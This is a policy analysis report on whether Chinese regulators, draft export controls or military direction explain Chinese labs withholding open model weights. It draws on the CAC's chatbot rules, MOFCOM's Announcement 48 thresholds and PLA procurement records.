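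The CAC doesn't wait for a threat to the regime before it acts, which limits the point about surveillance. In July 2026 it began enforcing rules on chatbots with human-like personas. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that platforms hosting such chatbots must submit a security assessment once they have more than 100,000 monthly users. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent went further and shut down the feature that let users create their own personas. The CAC's Shanghai office closed 14,000 chatbots. These virtual companions posed no apparent threat to the regime, and their users were already subject to the same identity checks and monitoring.

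The episode suggests that the CAC needs less reason to act than Webster thinks, since ordinary worries about content, minors and emotional dependence were enough. It also shows that companies may give up a product when the rule only requires an assessment, so a lab might stop publishing weights because it expects trouble, without receiving an order. Still, the chatbots were services with a large Chinese audience, which the CAC's rules cover. The case is weaker evidence of how the agency would treat model weights, which mostly programmers download.

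Webster considers other triggers more plausible: a cyber threat to Chinese interests, a demonstration that a model can help design a pathogen, or a major incident. Even then, he expects officials to consider milder remedies, such as filtering the training data. They may also believe they have time, because American labs are ahead and will probably run into new dangers first. If he is right, regulators would probably stop weight releases only after an identifiable event, perhaps one in the United States.

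### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched K3. It was the first time he had attended in person. The official translation of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), has one line on open source, a call to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He then said that AI must be "secure and controllable", with laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse. Near the end he called for better measures to "forestall loss of control".

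Some readers took the first line as a commitment. Homeland Security Newswire writes that Xi encouraged open source "without conditions", and according to ASPI the Wall Street Journal also read him as endorsing open models. Alex Colville, who writes the ASPI newsletter, disagrees because he thinks the Chinese phrase, 开源开放 ("open source and openness"), is vague enough to let Beijing exclude frontier models if it wants to. The phrase is a slogan from the 2017 national AI plan, and in March the state news agency Xinhua applied it to chip architecture.

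In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) reads the line as a restatement of existing policy, since China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative contained a very similar one. He had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed to open weights, because they are its best selling point abroad. He also notes that Xi closed with an old saying about wise men adapting to changing circumstances, which may have been a way to reserve the right to change course. Sheehan presents all this as a first draft.

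Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees more support for openness than Sheehan does. She thinks Beijing sees a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology and isn't ready to give it up. But she expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* also expects openness to continue for now, but argues that its future depends on whether Chinese companies still find it useful, which again points to the commercial explanation.

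The readings differ partly because "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy. Rebecca Arcesati of the think tank MERICS, also writing for DigiChina, lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She regards the phrase "loss of control" as new, since Xi had not publicly used it about AI before, and thinks it probably refers to systems that misbehave. It isn't clear that Xi shares the worries of Western safety researchers. Sheehan points out that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with content. If the CAC implements the speech, "risk" may again mean mostly forbidden text.

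Xi's tone on risk had hardened before Shanghai. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) notes that on 8 July he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Schaefer's forecast of tighter rules within a generally open policy therefore seems the most plausible reading. But the speech does little to explain a later halt, because Xi could have given the same speech whether he intended to keep allowing weight releases or to restrict them six months later.

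The speech may help explain why Alibaba promised, two days later, to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. K3 probably mattered more, but a large company also gains from being seen to follow the president's line.

### What CAC pressure would look like

The CAC's rules protect the public in mainland China, so a closure that the agency caused should affect Chinese users at least as much as foreigners. The weights would be missing from both Chinese download sites and Hugging Face, and the model might be unavailable in China even as a paid service. MOFCOM's draft export controls would instead tend to restrict foreigners and leave access in China normal. If a lab sells its closed flagship freely to the Chinese public, it has evidently satisfied the CAC about the service, though the agency might still object to the release of the weights.

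If the Cyberspace Administration were holding back releases, companies' filings with it would stall. A company might announce a model and then fail to add it to its Chinese chatbot for months, or launch it abroad first. A chip shortage could just as well explain one slow launch, so a run of delays across several labs would be better evidence of the agency's involvement.

Downloads might also disappear from Chinese sites. ModelScope, which Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation started in 2022, is the largest of these sites and the one to check. Alibaba could remove its own models from ModelScope for business reasons, but if models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai vanished in the same week, that would strongly suggest that somebody had ordered it. Removing models that were already public would be especially strong evidence, because a company gains little revenue by deleting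 a file that others have copied.

Officials would probably cite political content as the reason for a clampdown. Sheehan and Singer describe control of such content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. The stated reason might be a pretext, and the persona rules show how easily the CAC can combine child protection with "national security" in one document. The size of the affected models offers a way to check, because a small model can write a banned essay about as easily as a flagship can. A clampdown meant to control content should therefore reach small models too. If only the flagships closed, either the CAC had begun to grade models by capability or the reason lay elsewhere. Alibaba's closures before the summer of 2026 fit the CAC explanation badly, since the company kept publishing its smaller Qwen models throughout.

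## What would China's draft export controls do to open weights?

Export controls are more consistent than the CAC's rules with the idea that Beijing wants to keep its best models from foreigners. On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, which proposes requiring licences to export the weights of the largest Chinese models. But the ministry also promised automatic licences for companies that want to publish. If it keeps that promise, labs will still be able to publish after filing paperwork and perhaps waiting a little.

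### From the July meetings to the October draft

Three people familiar with MOFCOM's meetings with AI companies told Reuters in July that the scope of the limits was still under discussion, that they might apply only to future models, and that it was unclear when or whether they would take effect (Transpacifica quotes the main passages). The July discussions also covered closed models, but the October draft is narrower and lets foreigners keep using closed models over the internet.

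Company lobbying may explain the difference. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, wrote on 22 October that officials had started work on the revision in the first half of 2026 and had consulted research institutes, industry groups and leading companies. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), the account quoted two Beijing lawyers who said the AI entries had kept changing since a first draft months earlier and the final text reflected several of the companies' suggestions. The claim is plausible, though state media have an interest in making the process look consultative. If the dates are right, Kimi K3 can't have prompted the revision, because Moonshot launched it in mid-July, but it may have influenced where officials set the size threshold.

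The draft would revise the export catalogue that MOFCOM has maintained since 2001. Companies may not export technologies on the catalogue's prohibited list and need a licence to export those on its restricted list. In its questions and answers on the draft, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), MOFCOM calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country. But it is large for a routine revision. Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, and ban the export of 14 of the 40 outright. The previous revision, in July 2025, added one technology, removed three and modified one, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025).

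### What is already in force

Only one part of the announcement took effect at once. Under MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), companies must register with the ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies, until the revised catalogue takes effect. This includes exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. A company has to register if it does any of the following:

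- It transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
- It licenses technology located in China for use abroad.
- It lets a foreign owner take over the technology, as Meta tried to do when it bought the agent start-up Manus.
- It does anything else that MOFCOM later specifies.

The company has to name the recipient and the destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value of the deal. It decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

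None of the four situations mentions publishing weights, but the second probably covers it, since an open licence lets anyone abroad use the model. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), gives licensing model weights as an example of the second situation. A public download has no single recipient and no contract, but ChinaTalk's analysis of the draft (2026) points out that the form has a field for exports without a contract, which may be there for open releases.

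DeepSeek and MiniMax seem to have assumed that they had to register. Yuyuan Tantian reported that both had registered and had completed open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* repeated this the next day but relied on the same post, so there is only one source. If the report is accurate, registration delayed the two companies by less than a week.

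Nothing in the announcement lets MOFCOM refuse a registration, but registration gives the ministry advance notice of releases. One stated purpose is to guard against "potential export risks", which would be hard to do without sometimes contacting a company before it publishes. ChinaTalk found no earlier catalogue revision that came with interim registration, and thinks Beijing is collecting data to decide what to license.

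Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and MOFCOM apparently had not issued a final catalogue by early December. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a Global Times commentary published just after the deadline, still promised "immediate approval upon filing" for open source. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer on 3 December, still described the changes as a proposal. So registration was in force at that point, but the new bans and licences were not.

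Chinese companies also kept publishing weights. In late November, unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reported that China Telecom, a state-owned company, had trained an open-weight model on 8,192 Huawei chips. The model has 285 billion parameters (weights), far below the draft's size threshold, so it shows only that publication had not stopped altogether.

### Which models would need a licence

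For large models, the draft would restrict the export of "core technology". This includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), the underlying source code, the architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. A model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it.
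- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

The American government used the same threshold of 10^26 operations in a 2023 executive order. ChinaTalk, citing estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it. The largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

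The usual way to estimate training operations is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. Most large Chinese models are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the formula counts only these active ones. A model with 104 billion active parameters would use about 6.24 × 10^11 operations per training token, so it would reach 2 × 10^25 operations after about 32 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 160 trillion. The formula leaves out the reinforcement learning that labs do afterwards, so the true number of tokens needed would be somewhat lower.

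The parameter threshold counts all parameters, active or not, so a lab crosses it as soon as it decides to build a model with 2 trillion of them, before any training. Mixture-of-experts models therefore reach this threshold before the one for training operations. The case would be different for a model that used all 2 trillion parameters for every token, since its training would reach 10^26 operations after about 8 trillion tokens, but Chinese labs are short of chips and have little reason to build one.

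ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models that had crossed the parameter threshold by October: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. It expects the next models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and others to cross it too. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Within a year or so, the threshold may cover nearly every Chinese flagship model, unless labs keep their models just below it.

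The ranking condition is much vaguer, partly because the draft doesn't say whose rankings count. It covers overall performance, specialised capabilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, among other things. If a single testing organisation ranked models on all five, up to fifty could qualify, and there are many such organisations. A small, cheap model could qualify just by being popular. This may be why DeepSeek and MiniMax registered, since ChinaTalk's list of models above 2 trillion parameters includes none of theirs. Alternatively, they may have registered larger new models or been cautious.

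The size and ranking conditions probably apply whether or not a model was trained on "important data". The Straits Times describes them as applying to models trained on such data, which would make the rule much narrower but is probably a misreading. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary of the entries, lists training on important data as a separate ground for control. Jincheng Tongda & Neal also say that a model can fall outside the data rule and still be covered by the one on core technology.

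### Core data and important data

Chinese law has two categories of especially sensitive data, "important data" and the more sensitive "core data". Important data is, broadly, information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. For models offered as a service, the draft would ban the export of any trained on core data and require a licence to export any trained on important data. The rule could apply even if none of the original data left the country, because it covers the trained model.

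There are two exceptions for important data. One is for data that anyone can lawfully obtain publicly. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and three conditions are met: the important data doesn't substantially improve the model's ability to help develop core technologies in the field concerned, the company takes the necessary security measures, and the model doesn't reproduce the data in its output. For a model trained on 32 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 32 billion tokens. A general-purpose model trained mostly on public web pages would probably pass, but one trained on an electricity company's internal records might not.

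Outsiders can rarely see what data a lab used, so they could hardly check a claim by MOFCOM or a lab that the data rule had prevented a model's release, though they can usually compare a parameter count or a ranking with other sources.

### What the draft leaves open

The ministry's test for whether something is an export is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. In its answers, as IT之家's copy reproduces them, it applies the test to the ways in which Chinese companies sell models abroad. For a restricted model, the results are roughly as follows:

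| What the lab does | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Sells foreigners access through an API, app or website | No export licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices abroad | No export licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, which should be automatic |
| Gives the weights privately to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |
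| Shares weights that are already public | No export licence |

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) would exclude from the controls technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. An unreleased model isn't public yet, so its first release would need a licence. The ministry says it will grant these licences automatically and that companies will basically be able to export as soon as they file. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to rely on this as an exemption before the final rules appear, and Akin, another law firm, notes that MOFCOM has not released all the details.

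A closed API would require the least paperwork, so the draft gives labs a slight reason to keep their weights private. But if a lab wants foreign companies to run its model on their own servers, publishing the weights would be easier than a private deal, which would need an ordinary licence that officials could refuse. Once the weights were public, anyone could use them without a licence. A government trying to end open releases probably wouldn't write the rules this way.

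The ministry's answers give much less protection to models trained on core data. They exclude API access from the controls only for restricted models and don't mention prohibited ones. An automatic licence wouldn't help either, because nobody can get a licence to export a prohibited technology. If a Chinese model disappeared from foreign APIs as well as download sites, officials might therefore have placed it in the prohibited category.

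### What is the draft for?

China's commerce ministry says the controls are mainly meant to prevent misuse. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a ministry spokesperson warns that AI that writes and modifies malicious code could help non-state actors attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems. Some of the draft's entries fit this explanation well, such as a ban on exporting technology for generating malicious code above certain thresholds and a licence requirement for exporting AI that helps find software vulnerabilities.

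Fear of misuse doesn't explain the entry on large models well. A model's popularity and training efficiency have little to do with how dangerous it is. A ministry that was mainly afraid of misuse would also be unlikely to promise automatic permission to publish, since publication would give the weights to the people its spokesperson warned about. MOFCOM could reply that the two cyber entries already cover the dangerous capabilities, but then the large-model entry would need some other purpose.

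ChinaTalk thinks this entry, like those on chip design, memory chips and computing clusters, mainly protects intellectual property, while the rules on training data and cyber capabilities are mainly about state security. This fits the draft, which covers much of the technology that labs keep secret even when they publish weights. The ranking condition also makes more sense if the aim is to protect a lead, as does MOFCOM's promise to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts likewise say the catalogue should prevent the outflow of core technologies.

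Automatic licences are easier to explain if the draft is meant to protect intellectual property, because a lab can publish weights without revealing how it trained the model. Publication still gives away the architecture and lets competitors build on the result, so the protection would be loose. Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, and ChinaTalk doubts that he sees the two as separate justifications.

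A third interpretation is that Beijing wants leverage it can use later. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that China is making clear that it can cut off its open models, though it isn't doing so now. This has some precedent, since Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. In recent years MOFCOM has used the catalogue for technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare earth processing and battery materials. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) describes the controls on other goods that MOFCOM issued in October as part of a search for new sources of leverage.

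Open weights are harder to use as leverage against a single country than most other exports, because a lab can't publish them to one country and withhold them from another. China can slow deliveries of tunnel boring machines to India, as ChinaTalk says it has done, and still sell them to Australia. But if China stopped a lab from publishing weights, it would also deprive the developing countries that MOFCOM promises to help. A licensing system gives Beijing more precise control over private contracts, such as a deal to supply an American cloud company with weights that the public can't download.

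The leverage interpretation is also hard to test, because it fits both generous licensing now and refusals later. Refusals that began during a trade dispute and stopped once it was settled would be good evidence for it. Until something like that happens, ChinaTalk's interpretation seems to best explain the large-model entry, though officials may well have had several aims.

The draft is not strong evidence that Beijing sees open models as military assets. The ministry put it out for public comment under the Foreign Trade Law, and Akin notes that the catalogue is separate from China's controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. However, the ministry does refer to security, and a licence requirement goes further than ordinary product regulation.

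### What export controls would look like from outside

If a lab withheld a model's weights because of export controls, foreigners should still be able to use the model through an API. The same is true if the lab withheld them to protect its hosting revenue, so API access can't distinguish the two explanations. It would be more useful to know who can get the weights inside China. A lab protecting its hosting revenue has to keep the weights from Chinese cloud companies as well as American ones, whereas export controls give a lab no reason to refuse the Chinese ones. The revenue explanation would be difficult to defend if Alibaba and Baidu were hosting a Moonshot model whose weights no foreigner could obtain, or if a site offering the weights for download blocked foreign users.

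The thresholds might also visibly change what labs release. If the rules were a real burden, labs would publish models just below 2 trillion parameters, with several perhaps settling on about 1.9 trillion, and hold back larger ones. Labs could rush to release models before the final catalogue, because models that are already public would be exempt. After that, releases above the threshold should slow down at every affected lab at about the same time, including labs that earn little from their APIs.

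Short delays would be almost useless as evidence, since Moonshot and Alibaba each took more than a week to publish their summer flagship models even before the draft existed. DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly needed at most six days to register and publish. A lab that waited two weeks in 2027 might be completing paperwork or following its usual practice. A six-month delay would be longer than automatic licensing should take, as MOFCOM describes it, so either officials had stopped granting licences automatically or the lab had another reason to wait.

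Companies could also say that they were waiting for a licence. Nothing in the announcement forbids this, and a firm that wanted to reassure foreign developers would have good reason to do it. If several labs withheld their models and none mentioned licensing, that would be slight evidence against the export-control explanation.

### Wording that would turn delay into closure

The most important provision to check in the final catalogue is the automatic licence for first-time publication. If MOFCOM dropped that promise, or limited it to models outside the top ten, labs would need an ordinary licence to publish the models that matter most. MOFCOM could then stop the publication of new frontier weights even if it kept the exclusion for technology already in the public domain, because new models would never get there. Moving the weights of large models from the restricted list to the prohibited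 one would have the same effect.

The definition of "open source" could matter almost as much. Chinese officials and companies use the term loosely for models with downloadable weights, but stricter definitions also require developers to provide the code and information about the training data, which most Chinese labs don't do. If the final rules adopted a strict definition, few flagship models would qualify for automatic licensing.

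The ban on malicious-code technology could also cover general-purpose models, which are getting better at attacking computer systems without being designed for it. The ban seems to target specialised tools, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal think that whether a system is mainly designed for a sensitive use may be an important factor. But if MOFCOM applied the ban to any model that could do what the entry describes, a lab might be unable to legally publish its best model, however small. It would then have to remove the capability before publishing or keep the weights to itself.

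## What would state direction toward military or strategic use look like?

Export controls restrict who may receive a model. State direction would go further and reserve the model for military or strategic purposes. American officials would probably find this the most alarming of the four explanations. It's also the hardest to test, since both the state and the lab would have reasons to keep quiet.

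### Denial, reservation and leverage

People who say that China has "securitized" its models can mean that Beijing is denying them to foreigners, reserving them for the armed forces or security services, or using supply as leverage over countries that depend on them. A government could do any one of these without the others, and each would look different from outside.

To deny a model to foreigners, a state has to stop the lab from publishing the weights. If it doesn't want foreigners to use the model at all, it also has to restrict the API. Chinese companies could keep using the model and share the weights among themselves, though every extra copy makes a leak more likely.

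Leverage requires publication first, because a country has to depend on Chinese models before Beijing can threaten to cut it off. Homeland Security Newswire gives examples of this dependence. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched in March 2026, had some government funding and turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a Shanghai-based organization for AI cooperation, and the Newswire article warns that an institution that can spread a resource "can also meter it".

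But Beijing can't take back Rakuten's copy of V3. It could only withhold later models, and Rakuten could build its next model on something else. So the leverage is modest, and it would work better through private deals than through a general halt to publishing weights.

Luong counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen and argues that this open ecosystem helps Chinese labs stay near the frontier despite their shortage of computing power. If that's right, ending the release of model weights would also slow the domestic progress that Beijing wants to protect.

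### Why an army doesn't need secret weights

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can download a published model, run it on machines cut off from the internet, and train it further on military data without telling the lab. Reserving a model for the PLA therefore helps the PLA only if it also keeps something from a rival.

A rival might gain from using the same weights. The United States would gain little as long as the best Chinese open models trail the best American closed ones by a few months, since American forces can presumably get something better at home. Countries without strong labs of their own would gain more. The argument for reserving the weights for China's own use would become much stronger if Chinese models took the lead.

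A rival might also learn the model's weaknesses. Anyone who has the weights can test a model in private for as long as they like, looking for inputs that make it misread an image or recommend a bad decision. If the PLA uses a descendant of that model, some of the same inputs may work on it. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation (Cheung and Lau, 2025), found that some Chinese military analysts worry that open-source components could expose code and invite adversarial manipulation. Supporters of DeepSeek proposed safeguards such as watermarks and stricter authentication, which suggests they expected to manage the risk while using the model.

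The PLA could also avoid much of the problem by keeping its own modified version secret. An adversary would then have the public model but not the version the PLA deploys. This protection is imperfect, but it requires nothing from the lab and no change to the public release.

### What the PLA has asked for

Cheung and Lau found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025 that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware company from a coal-mining region whose products run mainly on Huawei chips. These are few documents for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen (Taipei Times, 2025).

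Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, have a larger collection. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, draw on thousands of AI-related PLA documents from three years. Some of them request models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-technology company iFlytek, for quite varied purposes:

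- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui wanted a training ground for cyber operations that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
- In May 2025 a research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B.
- In August 2025 a unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and comparing images.
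- Other notices sought DeepSeek models to command groups of unmanned vehicles and to support "psychological attack".

These documents show what PLA units wanted, but not whether the units received the systems or how well they worked. McFaul and Bresnick say that the collection can't support comprehensive claims about adoption. Cheung and Lau cite evaluations in which some Chinese military researchers complained of unstable outputs, including over-aggressive target assignments, and of tests too small to mean much.

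Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judges that the PLA and China's defence industry have very likely used both open and proprietary models for intelligence work, including models from foreign companies. If so, the PLA's use of a model isn't by itself evidence that the developer cooperated.

A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had aided China's military, and in December nine Republican lawmakers asked the Pentagon to add the company to a list of firms that allegedly do so, according to Republic World's *US Lawmakers Urge Pentagon To Add DeepSeek, Xiaomi to List of Firms* (2025). The official may have had intelligence that the public lacks. But the public procurement record fits a simpler explanation, that contractors built military tools on weights DeepSeek had released to everyone.

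McFaul and Bresnick add that, to their knowledge, commercial labs, not the government, develop China's most capable models. The PLA therefore benefits when those labs do well commercially. Officials who diverted a lab to military work might get a worse model than the one they could have downloaded.

### Guarding companies and people

Direct evidence of state direction is scarce, so people tend to infer it from signs that Beijing is tightening its control over the industry. The best-known example is Manus, a company whose AI agent browses the web and writes reports for users.

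Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind Manus, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until 2025, when it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Meta agreed to buy it that December for $2 billion. Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January and barred two co-founders from leaving the country in March. The NDRC, China's planning ministry, then prohibited the foreign investment and ordered the parties to cancel the completed purchase, The Decoder reported in *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. By August Meta was set to unwind the deal fully, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

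The measures were exceptional, and Beijing justified them on security grounds, so this was probably securitization in the sense Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde describe. They are much weaker evidence of state direction toward military or strategic use. The order determined who could own Manus, and nothing suggests that officials told the company what to build. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reported that Manus would become independent again, which would be surprising if Beijing had wanted its agents for the army. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was meant to deter similar deals and to build leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump. Both motives are consistent with protecting an industry. Officials also let Moonshot publish Kimi K3 a few months later, so their objection to the sale of Manus evidently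 did not extend to companies giving away their models.

Travel limits are harder to interpret. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* (The Straits Times, May 2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reported that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but extending them to private companies was unusual. Officials chose people by their importance to the country, regardless of seniority. By late September the requirement covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to a later Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026).

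New rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, took effect on 15 September and also give the government a broader legal basis for exit bans. They let officials stop citizens from leaving over certain export-control and technology violations (Zhou, 2026, *China's new exit and entry regulation*). The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes the rules as covering people deemed to endanger industrial or technological security.

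A state has an economic reason to keep its best engineers at home, so the travel restrictions need not indicate military direction, despite the comparison with nuclear scientists. In ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh points to American companies that offer salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers also know how to make the next model, which published weights don't reveal. Beijing can therefore restrict engineers' travel while still letting labs publish weights. It seems to have done so, since Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max three months after the first Bloomberg report.

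Still, officials could later use the limits to direct researchers toward military or strategic work. A list of strategically important researchers would help officials assign them to a military project, and researchers who need permission to attend conferences have a reason to cooperate. But the limits are about as consistent with ordinary protection as with state direction.

### State money and the draft bans

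The state can also influence a lab by investing in it, and it has invested more than the companies' share registers show. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the owners of five Chinese start-ups through corporate filings. None of the thirteen direct shareholders in Moonshot's Beijing company is a government body. But when WireScreen traced the funds and partnerships back to their investors, it found eighteen government bodies that together held 18.1% of the company. The largest was the national pension fund, with 7.4%. Government bodies held 4.9% of Z.ai.

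DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held 81.6% of its Chinese company, and a national AI fund held 0.28%. Under the reported terms of a June funding round, the fund was the only outside investor with a vote. It can't outvote Liang, but its vote may bring information and access that ordinary investors don't get. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang kept telling investors he was committed to artificial general intelligence. He had the same ambition before the state invested, so the investment had not visibly changed it.

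DeepSeek raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) more in October. The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* names the battery maker CATL and Tencent as two of the biggest investors. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions also took part. DeepSeek has begun spending more on data centres and on developing open-source models for use in China and abroad, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

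So far, none of this looks like state direction. Moonshot had by far the larger traced state share of the two, and it published the largest open model in the world. A pension fund that owns part of a start-up through a partnership probably wants a return, and WireScreen cautions that ownership is not control. Outsiders would learn more from the terms of the October round than from its size. It would be a real sign of direction if state investors received votes or board seats that Tencent did not, or a promise of first use of new models.

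Of the provisions in Announcement 48, two draft export bans come closest to reserving AI for the state. One covers models trained on core data. The other, Global Times reports, covers AI agents that serve national defence, key information infrastructure or core government affairs. The agent ban shows that officials expect such systems to exist, but it applies to systems that already do this work and doesn't require labs to build any. Most governments also restrict exports of military technology.

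The data ban could affect published models more. If the PLA gave a lab core data and the lab used it to train its flagship, the lab could no longer legally export that model, even if nobody had ordered the lab to withhold the weights. A lab that cared about foreign customers would avoid this by using the data only in a separate version for the military. The ban therefore gives labs a reason to keep military and civilian models separate, which would make it easier to go on publishing the civilian ones.

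### Could direction stay hidden?

All four signs fit an effort to protect an industry at least as well as they fit state direction. Someone who suspects state direction could reasonably reply that outsiders would see the same signs if Beijing were careful to hide it.

Labs already have commercial reasons to close their best models, so if an official asked Alibaba to keep one private, Alibaba could quietly comply and look just as it did in 2025. A hint might be enough for DeepSeek, because it is preparing to list in Shanghai, its newest investors include state institutions, and its researchers may need permission to travel. China's legal system also gives the state what the US Department of Homeland Security calls "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure, in an order reported by Khaleej Times' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026). The order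 describes DeepSeek as privately owned, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), but on this view private ownership offers little reassurance.

Public records may also omit the most relevant contracts. The PLA chooses which notices to publish, and companies such as Shanxi 100 Trust are eligible for classified work. DeepSeek is not routinely required to disclose anything, and it never announced its first outside funding round.

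Outsiders learned about that round anyway. In July 2026 a Chinese luggage maker, Anhui Korrun, told the stock exchange that it had put 40 million yuan into a fund that bought part of DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* reported that the filing listed Korrun's indirect share as 0.0114%, which implied that the whole company was worth about 351 billion yuan. Large projects involve many parties, some of which have their own disclosure duties.

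A serious military programme at a lab would involve many parties too, and it would probably leave traces in several places:

- **Staffing.** The lab would need people with security clearances and military knowledge. Known researchers might move to defence institutes or vanish from conferences.
- **Contracts.** CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* studied 338 organizations that supply the PLA with AI. Nearly three quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and those firms won 764 contracts, so private companies' military work is often visible.
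- **Computing.** Chinese labs are short of chips. A large military project would leave less capacity for customers, unless the state supplied more.
- **Publications.** Labs that publish weights usually publish technical reports with them. A lab might stop writing about certain subjects, or its staff might begin to write with authors from military universities.

The PLA has also been fairly open about sensitive purchases. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100 chips asked for them in a public notice, even though American export controls cover them.

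Each sign of state direction could have another cause. A lab may stop publishing its methods because competitors copy them, and it may run short of chips because it has too many customers. Several signs at the same lab within a few months would be harder to explain without state direction.

The reply works well against direction that changes what a lab does, but much less well against a quiet veto, because a lab needs no new staff, contract or computing power to withhold a file. If an official asked Alibaba not to publish one model, outsiders might never find out. Even if they did, they could infer little about military use, since officials might want the veto for any of the reasons behind the export controls.

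### What state direction predicts

The three strategic uses lead to different expectations about a withheld model:

| What to check | Denial to foreigners | Reservation for security services | Leverage over other countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign API access | Ends or narrows, unless Beijing objects only to foreigners holding the weights | Ends | Depends on the country |
| Access inside China | Normal | Ends or narrows | Normal |
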